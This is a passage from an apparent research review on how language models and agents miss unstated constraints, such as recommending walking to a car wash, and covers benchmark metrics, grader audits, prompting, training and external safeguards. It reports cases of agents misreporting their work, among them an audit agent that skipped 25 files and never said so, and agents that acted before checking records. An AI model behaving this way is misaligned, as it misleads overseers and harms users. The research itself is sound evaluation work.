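|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
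| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

All ten models over-activate more often than they under-activate. The usual accuracy score, pA, therefore flatters every one of them, by half the difference between the two error rates:

pA − balanced accuracy = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

The overstatement ranges from 4 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 for GPT-5.4, so the ranking also changes. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

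Models with similar selectivity can still make different mistakes. Based on each model's most frequent answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly kept the constrained action in 29 scenarios and missed the constraint in 8. GPT-OSS-120B, with nearly the same selectivity, made these errors in 19 and 14 scenarios, respectively. The difference matters because over-activation is often the less harmful error. Driving to buy a gift card still gets the card, while walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. A cautious system can be useful and still score badly, so a report should give pA and pR as well as S.

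The human raters scored 0.867. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, and by less than the uncertainty in its own score. The human figure is optimistic because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. A scenario passed only if at least four of five raters chose the constrained action in one version and at most one did in the other, so the selection rule alone guarantees a score of at least 0.6. The raters were also a trained group of 22 who sometimes saw revised versions of scenarios they had already judged. A fair human baseline would need new people who had no part in selecting the scenarios.

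The added clauses help to explain the wrong answers. Compared with adding the irrelevant clause, stating the constraint raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and 7 or less for the other models. GPT-OSS-120B was right 98% of the time when the constraint was stated, so it mostly erred on these questions by failing to bring up the unstated fact.

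### Cue strength, masking and early answers

High selectivity shows that removing the constraint changes the answer at one strength of the cue, but the constraint might not hold against a stronger cue. Varying the cue tests this, as the distance sweeps did for the car wash, where most curves shifted but none became flat. This method requires many versions of each scenario, and the finest measurements require access to the model's probabilities.

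Masking starts with a prompt that produced a bad answer, rather than with newly written scenarios. The researcher removes or replaces one phrase at a time to find which one changes the answer. This suits long, messy inputs where nobody knows in advance which detail was the cue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents by deleting one of the ten documents the agent saw at one step and rerunning the search from there. But the result depends on what replaces the missing piece, as the unstable ratios from the car-wash prompts showed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting whole steps from an agent's run, because this leaves the agent in a situation that would not normally arise, and recommends letting the agent redo the step.

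Neither method shows when the answer formed. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, much as the grid experiments did. Brief changes of answer can make the commitment point seem later than it is, so they accepted a new answer only after it had lasted a minimum number of sentences. With a minimum of two, for example, the series C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D becomes C, C, C, C, C, C, D, D. The stray B disappears, and the real change to D is recorded one sentence late.

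How often the answer changed depended heavily on the task. When models picked one tool from a list, their choice stayed the same from before the reasoning to the end in 87% to 99% of cases. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, the answer stayed the same in only 8% to 31% of cases. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) instead used the probabilities of the answers after each step to locate a sharp commitment boundary.

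A forced answer is easy to misread. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates two questions that one cut can confuse: whether the model can give the right answer now, and whether that answer stays right at every later cut. It also discards replies in which the model resumes its reasoning instead of answering, since those measure a longer chain than the researcher intended. Late in the reasoning, the model may only be copying. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small models worked towards their answers step by step on school mathematics, but when given a finished chain they tended to read off the answer written in it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) adds a useful comparison, a second model that reads the same partial reasoning and predicts the final answer, or replies that it can't tell yet. If the forced answer is settled while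 the reader still can't tell, the text has not yet revealed the choice. (Unfinished reasoning needs care in any such test, since Jo nearly drew the wrong conclusion from traces that had hit a length limit.)

A model may have made a check even if its answer never changes, because a check can confirm the first answer. Forcing the model to answer before it finishes reasoning, on both versions of a pair, would help show whether it did. If it leans towards walking at the start of both and switches to driving only where the car is needed, its reasoning has acted as a check. If it recommends walking throughout both, the need for the car did not change its answer at any point in the reasoning.

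### Editing an agent's history

The experiments with running totals measured the pull of a model's earlier output by replacing its past answers with right or wrong ones. Inserting material also makes the context longer, so a control is needed to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the added length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) therefore compared inserted blocks of history with irrelevant text.

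Agents are also harder to test because their mistakes change the world as well as their history. Suppose an agent has charged a customer twice, and a researcher deletes the second charge from its history but leaves it in the accounts. The history is now false, and any new error may come from that rather than from the influence of the agent's past. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates these two causes by restoring the environment as well as editing the history. A full test would have four runs: the double charge in both the history and the accounts, in neither, in the history alone, and in the accounts alone.

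Restoring an environment can also go wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends rerunning the agent rather than guessing from the log what it would have done, and measuring how often a restored run agrees with the original when nothing has been changed. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether a difference after an edit comes from the edit or from an imperfect restoration.

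### Was there a check the agent could have made?

An agent's log records which files it opened, which searches it ran and when it acted, so a reviewer can see whether it skipped an available check. The final result often doesn't show this. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of an airline booking agent's failures left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which GPT-5.6-terra never opened 25 of 100 files and didn't mention this in its report. In another case, the agent compiled code files without reading them, which can look like a check in the log even though the agent saw none of the files' contents.

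The program that Lin and colleagues used to detect premature actions records each fact the agent has established, along with its source and the record it belongs to. Their benchmark also shows why a questionnaire can't replace observing the agent act. When asked to allow, block or defer a proposed action, Claude Opus 5 was right in 97.7% of cases in the Claude Code harness. When it had to investigate and carry out a single action itself, it succeeded in 60.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so haste doesn't explain the whole gap, but an agent that judges proposed actions well won't necessarily investigate well before acting.

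A ledger shows what the agent had read, not what it relied on. To find out if a skipped lookup mattered, a researcher has to go back and insert it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state just before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent carry on. It then subtracts the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes back in at the same point:

effect of the new action = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action replayed

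Suppose the agent succeeds in eight of ten replays when it reads the customer's record first, and in six of ten with the placebo, because a fresh run sometimes recovers by luck. The lookup then accounts for only 20 percentage points of the 80% success rate.

### Graders that mislead

Many researchers use another language model to grade free-form answers and long logs. Li and colleagues audited one such judge on 480 CORE-100 responses whose correct grades they knew from the letter each response chose. In one condition, the judge's instructions included the scenario's constraint, for instance that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when it was grading the version without that constraint. The judge marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. This would have lowered measured accuracy on all 120 responses to these versions from 80% to below 1%, and made a careful model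 look like one that always over-activates.

The same judge graded all 480 responses correctly when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response. It had also correctly graded every response where the constraint applied, under either set of instructions, so auditing only those responses would have revealed no errors.

Detection in agents also depends on how much of the agent's work the judge is given. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge given only the goal and the final answer with one given every step, which can therefore detect a skipped eligibility check. Simple programs that check for policy violations also need auditing. Of those that Reddy and colleagues wrote, one was right all 161 times it flagged an action, and another was right only 5% of the time.

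A benchmark score can be misleading even when each response is graded correctly. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied with impossible requests 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but their calculation leaves out responses in which the model recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark also consists of impossible requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

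### Famous questions and forced choices

Pairs offer some protection against memorised answers to famous questions, since a model that has only learned to answer "drive" will also give that answer to the customer who wants a gift card. But a model could learn the gift card version too once enough people have written about it, so unpublished scenarios are safer.

Forced choice makes scoring reliable. At least 99.3% of each model's CORE-100 responses had a readable letter. But it also shows the right action to a model that might not have thought of it, and it rules out sensible replies such as asking where the car is. Asking for a reason as well, as Wunderlich did, may change the choice. A forced choice can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is in ordinary use, and it gives little evidence of whether an agent would have stopped to ask.

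### A protocol for a new system

1. **Collect decisions the system will really face.** For each one, write down the cue, the action it favours and the fact that should overrule it. Avoid well-known puzzles.
2. **Write two versions that differ in that fact alone.** For an agent, keep the request the same and change a record in a test copy of its environment. Add a version that states the constraint and one with an irrelevant clause of the same length.
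3. **Have five people judge each version.** Keep the pair only if at least four agree on each answer and the answers differ. Use other people for any human baseline.
4. **Run the system as its users will meet it,** with the same instructions, tools and reasoning settings, and at least seven times per version. Give some of the scenarios in free form as well as with fixed options.
5. **Score choices and actions by program where possible.** If a language model has to grade, tell it only what is true in the version it is grading, and check a sample by hand, especially from the versions without the constraint.
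6. **Report pA, pR and selectivity, with a margin of error based on the number of scenarios.** Seven answers to one scenario are not seven independent results. With 100 pairs, GPT-5.4's selectivity of 0.61 had a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.70, and with 25 pairs the interval would be about twice as wide.
7. **Investigate the failures according to their type.** If the system misses constraints, weaken the cue, state the constraint and force early answers to find out where the fact drops out. If the failures come late in long tasks, rerun them with a corrected history and a matching environment. If an agent acted too soon, find the lookup it skipped, insert it and compare the result with a placebo replay.

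## What makes a check happen

The simplest way to make a model check before acting is to ask it to in the prompt. Paired scenarios can show whether the request makes the model more selective or only more cautious.

### Asking for a check

Li and colleagues tried three instructions on CORE-100: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be accomplished, and to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. They preregistered their analysis and gave each instruction to four models, for twelve comparisons. The table shows each model's selectivity without an instruction and how much each instruction changed it.

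| Model | No instruction | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.637 | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |

Half of the changes are negative. If no instruction had any effect and the twelve tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold in about 46% of such studies (1 − 0.95^12). After correction for multiple tests, only the +0.041 change for DeepSeek R1 remained significant, a small gain in a model that was already among the most selective.

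A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and to ask whether its answer would still work. The researchers left this instruction out of the main analysis because it hints at the contrast they were measuring. With it, DeepSeek R1's over-activation rate rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with a constraint hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the harm.

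The answer format may have made these instructions less effective. CORE-100 requires the chosen letter on the first line, so a model that reasons only in its visible reply has to choose before listing anything. DeepSeek R1 reasons before its visible answer, which may be why one instruction helped it. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and the same instruction lowered its selectivity. The researchers tested only one wording of each instruction, so other prompts might work better.

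### Why one prompt had looked like a fix

Listing conditions had seemed much more useful on HOB, the larger benchmark, which has no minimal pairs. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. These scores are the percentage of all 500 prompts for which all ten answers were right.

An instruction meant to help Llama 4 Scout detect constraints made it worse at detecting them, though its total score did not show this. Li and colleagues found that its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a constraint and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on prompts without one.

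GPT-5.4 improved from 71.8% to 82.4% on prompts with a constraint and from 58.9% to 70.9% on prompts without one, so greater caution cannot explain its gain. On CORE-100, however, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy on prompts with a constraint and raised its over-activation by about 5 points.

The researchers do not attribute this disagreement to any single difference between the benchmarks. The all-ten rule may be one cause, because it magnifies small improvements. A model that answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting all ten answers right, while one at 97% has about a 74% chance. HOB also allowed free-form replies, which let GPT-5.4 list the conditions before it chose, and a language model graded those replies. Some of the gain may therefore be real, but HOB cannot show how much.

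### Writing the goal before the answer

A structured answer format can require a model to state the goal before it recommends anything. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested the STAR format, in which the model fills in four headings in order: Situation, Task, Action and Result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the 100-metre car-wash question correctly in none of 20 runs without STAR and in 17 of 20 with it. Adding details about the user and the car raised this to 19.

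The replies suggest that STAR helped by getting the model to state the hidden constraint, that the car must get to the car wash. The Task heading was about the car in all 17 correct runs, as in "Get your car to the car wash," and about the person in the three failures. But the model may have already made its choice when it wrote the heading, and the wording may have been an early sign of that choice.

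The benefit depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in 100 of 100 runs with a ten-line STAR prompt. Jo then placed the same four headings inside the more than 60-line working prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

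Jo attributes the drop to the order of the answer and the reasoning. The longer prompt included the instruction "Lead with specifics", and one reply began "Short answer: Walk." before working through a STAR breakdown that correctly identified the constraint. The reply contained all the reasoning a check needs, but the reasoning came too late to change the recommendation. Order is a plausible cause, but the experiment didn't isolate it, because the longer prompt also changed the model's role, the desired length and much else. None of the three conditions tested Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the experiment doesn't show how much STAR contributed to the perfect score.

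In July, Jo tested Qwen3-8B with the STAR format, and the model recommended walking every time, with thinking on or off. With no system prompt, it had recommended walking in 85% of sampled runs. The difference of three runs in 20 could be chance, but the format did not help. Jo suggests that having to fill in an "Action" heading early commits the model to an answer.

Yet the same heading was there when Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. The February replies suggest a simpler explanation, that the format determines when a model states its goal but not which goal it states. In one of the July runs, Qwen3-8B treated the question as a choice between two ways of travelling, and its answer under "Action" was to walk. A format can give a model the chance to check its answer, but the check will fail if the model has written down the wrong goal. None of Jo's experiments included a question where walking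 was right, so they don't show whether STAR improves selectivity or just makes "drive" more likely.

### More room to think

Reasoning before the answer made little difference in the same July experiment. Jo let Qwen3-8B write up to 4,096 tokens and tested it under five system prompts. With thinking on, it recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, the same range as with thinking off. Thinking may have corrected a few answers, since nine of the ten correct recommendations in the whole experiment came from runs with thinking on.

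An earlier version of the experiment had suggested a much larger benefit from thinking. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in only 45% to 95% of thinking runs. But 35 of those runs gave no recommendation, and Jo read them and found that 31 had hit the limit mid-thought. When Jo reran the thinking runs with the higher limit, none were cut off and the improvement disappeared.

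The error comes from counting unfinished runs in the denominator. Suppose 17 of 20 runs would end in "walk" and 3 in "drive", but the token limit stops 8 of the 17 before they finish. The share of runs that recommend walking drops from 85% to 45% (9 of 20), although no answer has changed. Among the 12 finished runs, 75% recommend walking. That is still too low, because runs that need more tokens may differ from runs that finish early. Unfinished runs should have their own column, but raising the limit and rerunning them is better.

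### Does thinking make models overcautious?

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* makes the stronger claim that thinking itself causes heavy over-activation, whatever the budget. Li and colleagues tested four models with thinking budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy on prompts without a constraint was at most 22%, compared with 60% to 79% for the same models in the paper's main test. They also report similar harm from prompts that ask for reasoning.

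The preregistered study found almost no such effect. The table shows how many percentage points two instructions added to over-activation in each study, for the four models that both studies tested.

| Model | Step by step: program reads the choice | Step by step: model grades the reply | List conditions: program reads the choice | List conditions: model grades the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.3 | +40.4 | −2.7 | +35.1 |
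| DeepSeek R1 | +1.3 | +56.9 | +3.6 | +53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | +46.8 | +4.9 | +44.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.5 | +63.7 | −1.3 | +54.4 |

In the study with the large effects, Qwen3-32B graded every reply, using a prompt from the group's earlier work. The paper does not state whether the grader was given the constraint when grading replies to prompts that lacked it. The CORE-100 audit showed that a grader given the constraint can mark nearly every correct answer to such prompts as wrong. These errors would look like over-activation. The scenarios and reply formats also differed between the studies, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the grader caused the large effects.

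DeepSeek R1 always reasons and has no budget setting, so the budget recorded for it had no effect. Its accuracy on prompts without a constraint should therefore have stayed at about 76%, but in the budget test it was between 17% and 20%. Something other than the amount of thinking must have changed, most likely the grading. On CORE-100, where a program read the choices, the same model over-activated only 12% of the time. The budget results also list an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible.

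The claim therefore lacks good support. The paper's explanation, that reasoning prompts make models mention the constraint whether or not it applies, relies on the same grades. Li and colleagues did not vary thinking budgets on CORE-100, so it is still unclear whether longer thinking improves or harms selectivity.

### Training a check in

Training might work better than prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, because it can change what the model relies on. This is mostly untested for hidden constraints. Li and colleagues list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the remedies not yet tried on their scenarios. They also suggest a learned gate that would control, for each prompt, when to insert the activations that represent the constraint. The argument for training is based on related problems and on arithmetic.

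One method is to give exceptions more weight. In the earlier example of 95 ordinary training examples and five exceptions, the pushes on the cue balanced at a margin of 2.94. If each exception counts w times, the balance moves to:

margin = ln(95 / 5w)

The margin is 1.34 with w = 5 and falls to zero with w = 19, at which point training no longer favours following the cue. But this weighting requires someone to know which examples are the exceptions. Wrongly labelled examples also contradict the cue, so they can be mistaken for exceptions, and counting one 19 times teaches the model the error. Five heavily weighted examples are also few enough for a large network to memorise without learning the rule.

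Training on counterfactual pairs avoids the need to find exceptions. Each scenario is paired with another that has the same cue but the opposite right answer, so the cue alone doesn't predict the answer. If training rewards a pair only when both answers are right, a model that is always cautious gets no reward either.

The closest evidence comes from the game-playing agents described earlier. A little variation in training helped them greatly in CoinRun but not in the cheese maze. A model trained on pairs about car washes and sofas might likewise learn only about those subjects, or about the phrases writers use when they remove a constraint. A fair test would use kinds of constraint absent from the training data.

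Training can reward agents for gathering information. In the earlier example, acting at once earned an average reward of 0.95. If the time spent checking lowers the reward by 0.08, checking earns 0.92, so each check would need a bonus of more than 0.03 to earn more than acting at once. The bonus would also reward pointless checks, and an agent could collect it by opening any file.

A better correction is to penalize failure according to how much it harms the user. If a failure scores −1 instead of 0, acting at once earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, and checking earns more even without a bonus. Without that bonus, the agent has no reason to check where nothing can go wrong.

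Rewards can change how often a model explores or calls a tool, as shown by results from 2025 and 2026 such as Schmied and colleagues' bonus for trying untried buttons and the voice assistant in *Never Stop Thinking*. Neither of these two results shows that a model learned to do so only when it was worthwhile. A penalty for unnecessary tool calls could discourage worthwhile checks if, like Yang and colleagues' penalty, it treats double-checking as unnecessary.

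### Checks outside the model

The software around an agent can supply a check that does not depend on what the model has learned. Five kinds are common, and each catches different errors.

| Safeguard | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before an irreversible step | Actions that the user recognises as wrong | The user approves by habit, or the request leaves out the decisive fact |
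| Dry run, which lists an operation's effects without carrying it out | A wrong target, or more deletions than intended | Nobody reads the list, or it omits effects on other systems |
| Backup | Nothing beforehand, but it limits the loss | It sits beside the original, or nobody has tested restoring it |
| Limited permissions | Actions outside what the task needs | The agent finds a broader credential, or misuses a permission it needs |
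| Rereading the state just before acting | Facts that changed after the agent looked | The state changes again before the action lands, or the agent rereads the wrong record |

Limited permissions come closest to gating. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete a storage volume, the deletion fails, however necessary an error message made it seem. In the PocketOS case, the token was too broad to provide this protection. Permissions also can't prevent every mistake, because an agent that needs permission to issue refunds can use it to issue the wrong one.

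A dry run or a fresh reading of the state becomes a deliberative check only when something compares the result with the goal and can stop the action. To detect whether a record has changed since the agent read it, a short software rule often works better than the model's judgment. The agent notes the record's version number when reading it, and the system rejects the agent's change if the number is different when the change arrives. The record can't change between the comparison and the action, but the rule protects only against changes to that record.

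Confirmation relies on a person, who can also act on a cue without a check. Someone who has approved 199 harmless requests in a row has learned to press "approve" when the confirmation box appears. If the 200th request would erase the customer database, the box looks the same, and the user may approve the request without reading it.

Users are less likely to approve a request without reading it if the software asks rarely and shows them what is at stake. Rare requests are unusual enough to read, and a message such as "This erases the live customer database and its only backup" gives the user a fact to check, unlike "Continue?" A company can measure the problem by occasionally inserting a fake request that users should refuse and counting how many approve it.

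### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would make an agent slow and its users inattentive, so a system needs a rule for when to check. A check is worthwhile if:

(chance that it changes the action) × (loss avoided when it does) > (cost of the check)

This is a more convenient form of the earlier formula for the value of looking. The two are equivalent because a look that never changes the action has no value. The figures below are invented.

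Suppose that one database deletion in 1,000 is aimed at the wrong database, and that a careful reviewer notices 80% of these. A review then has a 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 chance of changing the action. If losing the database costs $500,000, the review is worth 0.0008 × $500,000 = $400. A minute of the reviewer's time costs about $2, so the agent should ask. At these costs, it should ask whenever the chance of changing the action is above about one in 250,000.

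Opening a file is the opposite case. Suppose that the agent picks the wrong file one time in ten and that asking the user would always prevent this. The chance of changing the action is 0.1, or 125 times as high as for the deletion. But opening the wrong file wastes about a second, worth perhaps one cent, so asking saves a tenth of a cent on average. Interrupting the user costs more than that, and the agent should just open the file. Opening it is also a way of looking, because the contents show whether it was the right one. (The sum changes if opening the file runs a program or exposes private data.)

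A rule based only on how often the agent is wrong would get both cases backwards. The value of a review also depends on the other safeguards and on how carefully the reviewer checks. A tested backup in another place might reduce the loss from $500,000 to $5,000, which would reduce the value of the review from $400 to $4. Without a backup, the review would be worth $25 if the reviewer approves by habit and notices only 5% of wrong deletions.

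A check can change an action for the worse, which the simple rule ignores. A cautious reviewer may block deletions that should go ahead, just as a model can over-activate. The expected loss from these mistakes should also be counted against the check.

### When thinking costs more than it saves

The cost of a check includes whatever happens while the agent waits. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, measured this with simulated agents that rescue valuable objects from fires, floods and wind. Simulators often freeze while a language model chooses its next action, which makes thinking free. The researchers kept theirs running at 30 frames per second:

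frames that pass = (seconds spent thinking) × 30, rounded up

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 13 seconds per decision on average, so the agent stood still for about 390 frames each time. The next table shows the share of the objects' total value that agents saved in the fire scenes, with damaged objects counted at half their value.

| Agent | World frozen during thinking | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
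| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Simple fixed rules | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved more than twice as much as the fixed rules when the world was frozen while it decided, but less than a third as much when the world kept moving. Its choices were better than the rules' choices, but the fire had moved on by the time it made them. Across the three hazards, it averaged only four actions per scene, compared with 26 for the rules.

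Some deliberation still helped. Averaged over all three hazards, GPT-3.5 saved 0.25 of the value and the fixed rules saved 0.19, because GPT-3.5 needed only 2.5 seconds per decision and chose better targets. Decision times depend on the model and its servers, and each hazard had only 25 test scenes, so the ranking is weak evidence of how newer systems would compare.

Zheng and colleagues then let the agent act first, with a check running in the background. Fixed rules started the agent towards a nearby object, while a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 processed the latest view of the scene and could redirect the agent. In one example, the model rated the current action inappropriate and sent the agent to a handbag worth five points. Adding this check raised the average from 0.19 to 0.37.

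A second design had a language model plan several targets ahead, which saved 0.40 without the background check and 0.44 with it. The check helped less here, presumably because the plans left fewer poor choices to correct. This design also reread the state to calculate how stale a plan was, based on the time elapsed, the agent's movement, changes in the objects and the spread of the hazard. It made a new plan when the staleness score crossed a threshold. Changes to valuable objects counted for more, so the system spent its planning time where a mistake would do the most harm.

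Acting first works in the fire scenes because a few steps towards the wrong object are easy to reverse. But if a system deleted a database while a check ran in the background, the data would be gone before the check finished.

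## How it compares with human impulsivity

People also start to act before they have finished thinking, and can sometimes stop in time. Psychologists use the name "impulsivity" for several tendencies of this kind, which have much less in common than the shared name suggests. Whether the word fits a model that tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash therefore depends on which tendency is meant.

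### Four things called impulsivity

Four shoppers can each be impulsive in a different way. Ann acts on too little information when she buys a sofa without measuring her front door. Ben fails to stop a response that has already started when he decides against a free biscuit but his hand keeps reaching for it. Carl prefers a sooner reward when he takes a $100 refund today although the shop would pay him $150 in three months. Dana acts rashly under strong emotion when she buys champagne for strangers after hearing good news.

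Fenneman, Frankenhuis and Todd distinguish two kinds of impulsivity. As van Baal, Hohwy and colleagues explain in a reply, *Fenneman, Frankenhuis, and Todd's (2022) review of formal impulsivity models*, information impulsivity means acting without fully considering the consequences, and temporal impulsivity means choosing sooner outcomes over later ones. In the running example, a job seeker who looks at too few vacancies to notice the best one shows information impulsivity, while one who takes the job available now and misses a better one that opens soon afterwards shows temporal impulsivity. Neither is always a mistake, because when jobs are scarce, a careful and patient searcher can lose months of wages waiting for an offer that never comes.

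In their reply, Van Baal and colleagues accept this distinction and extend it. They argue that a preference for sooner rewards is almost no evidence of whether a person stopped to think. Someone may spend months with financial advisers before deciding to start enjoying their retirement savings, which is a present-oriented choice made with great care. Other people put the future first without thinking, turning down pleasures out of habit and regretting it later.

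The machine behaviour resembles Ann's. *Is impulsive behavior adaptive in harsh and unpredictable environments?* defines information impulsivity as "choosing to act without gathering or considering information" about the consequences. The agents described earlier that issued a refund before reading the customer's record failed to gather information, while the models that recommended walking to the car wash had the information they needed but failed to consider it. The word "choosing" fits less well, since a model that answers immediately may not have chosen to skip anything.

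A preference for immediate rewards over later ones is harder to find in models. Those that stopped trying new buttons in the bandit games chose a familiar reward now over information that would have increased later rewards. This looks like temporal impulsivity, but a perfectly patient model would behave the same way if it put no value on information.

### Too little evidence or the wrong evidence

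Ann's kind of error has a standard mathematical description, in which a decision works like a running tally. Noisy evidence for two options comes in bit by bit, and the decider responds when the tally reaches a boundary on one side or the other. *The Drift Diffusion Model*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the two quantities that matter most. The drift rate, v, is the average evidence for one option over the other. The boundary separation, a, is the amount of evidence the decider requires. If the noise has a strength of 1 and the tally starts midway between the boundaries:

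error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(av))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

A positive v means the evidence favours the right answer. The table applies the formulas to five invented deciders, with time in arbitrary units.

| Decider | a | v | Error rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, good evidence | 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Hasty, good evidence | 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.23 |
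| Careful, weak evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Hasty, misleading evidence | 1 | −1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Careful, misleading evidence | 2 | −1 | 88% | 0.76 |

Haste more than doubles the error rate when the evidence is good. Weak evidence raises a careful decider's error rate just as much, so you can't identify haste from the error rate alone. A hasty decider with good evidence and a careful decider with weak evidence both err 27% of the time, and they differ only in how long they take. When the evidence points the wrong way, a careful decider makes more errors than a hasty one, because it gathers more of the misleading evidence before deciding.

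The car-wash errors seem to come more from misleading evidence than from haste. In most of the models tested, the short distance outweighed the need for the car, so more thinking of the same kind should only strengthen the case for walking. That would explain why Qwen3-8B recommended walking about as often with thinking switched on as without it. The same explanation fits the larger vision models that scored below chance on conflicting pictures.

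Another fault is a tally that starts too close to the wrong boundary. If v = 1 and the tally starts a quarter of the way from the wrong boundary to the correct one, the error rate is 36% with a = 2 and about 14% with a = 4. Waiting for more evidence helps because good evidence then has time to overcome the initial bias. GPT-OSS-20B's moves in the grid may be an example, because it began with a general bias towards moving right that its reasoning often corrected.

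These similarities are only mathematical. Psychologists built the tally for people who receive noisy evidence over time, as when they judge a flickering display, whereas a language model has the whole prompt from the start. Psychologists also need response times to estimate a and v, and a model's response time depends largely on its servers. The number of reasoning tokens isn't a good substitute, since a model may keep writing long after its preference has settled.

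### Stopping a response that has started

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how well people can stop an action. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version. A person presses a left or right key to match an arrow. On a quarter of trials, a stop signal such as "XX" replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person must not press the key. The computer lengthens the delay after each success and shortens it after each failure, until the person stops about half the time.

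The standard explanation is a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person presses the key. Nobody can observe the moment at which a person succeeds in stopping, but the race allows an estimate. Suppose someone normally takes 500 ms to respond and stops half the time when the signal comes 250 ms after the arrow. The two processes are then evenly matched, so the stop process must also finish at around 500 ms:

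stopping time ≈ 500 − 250 = 250 ms

Verbruggen and colleagues warn that this popular shortcut is biased, partly because a few very slow responses inflate the average. They recommend using the whole range of response times instead. If a person fails to stop on 45% of signals and has 200 ordinary trials, the researcher takes the 90th fastest response time and subtracts the average delay from it.

The estimate also assumes that the stop process starts on every signal, but sometimes it doesn't, which the guide calls a trigger failure. Suppose that response times form a bell curve around 500 ms with a standard deviation of 100 ms, and that stopping always takes 250 ms. If the signal appears together with the arrow, the person should fail to stop less than 1% of the time. If the stop process doesn't start on one signal in ten, the failure rate rises to about 11%, and an earlier signal can't bring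 it below 10%. Signals with no delay can therefore distinguish a slow stop process from one that didn't start.

A model's failure to consider a hidden constraint is more like the trigger failure. Thousands of extra tokens remove any time pressure, so if the model still recommends walking, slowness can't be the reason.

The race between acting and stopping has no obvious counterpart in a language model. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, a review of laboratory tests, distinguishes action restraint (holding back a response) from action cancellation (halting one already under way), and lists the stop-signal task as the only test of cancellation. A model produces each token whole, so it cannot cancel one partway through. It can retract a sentence in the next one, but that is a correction of something already written. Engineers have built races around models, such as the browser rule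 that cancelled a click if the page had changed, but in those systems ordinary software does the cancelling.

### Actions that the surroundings set off

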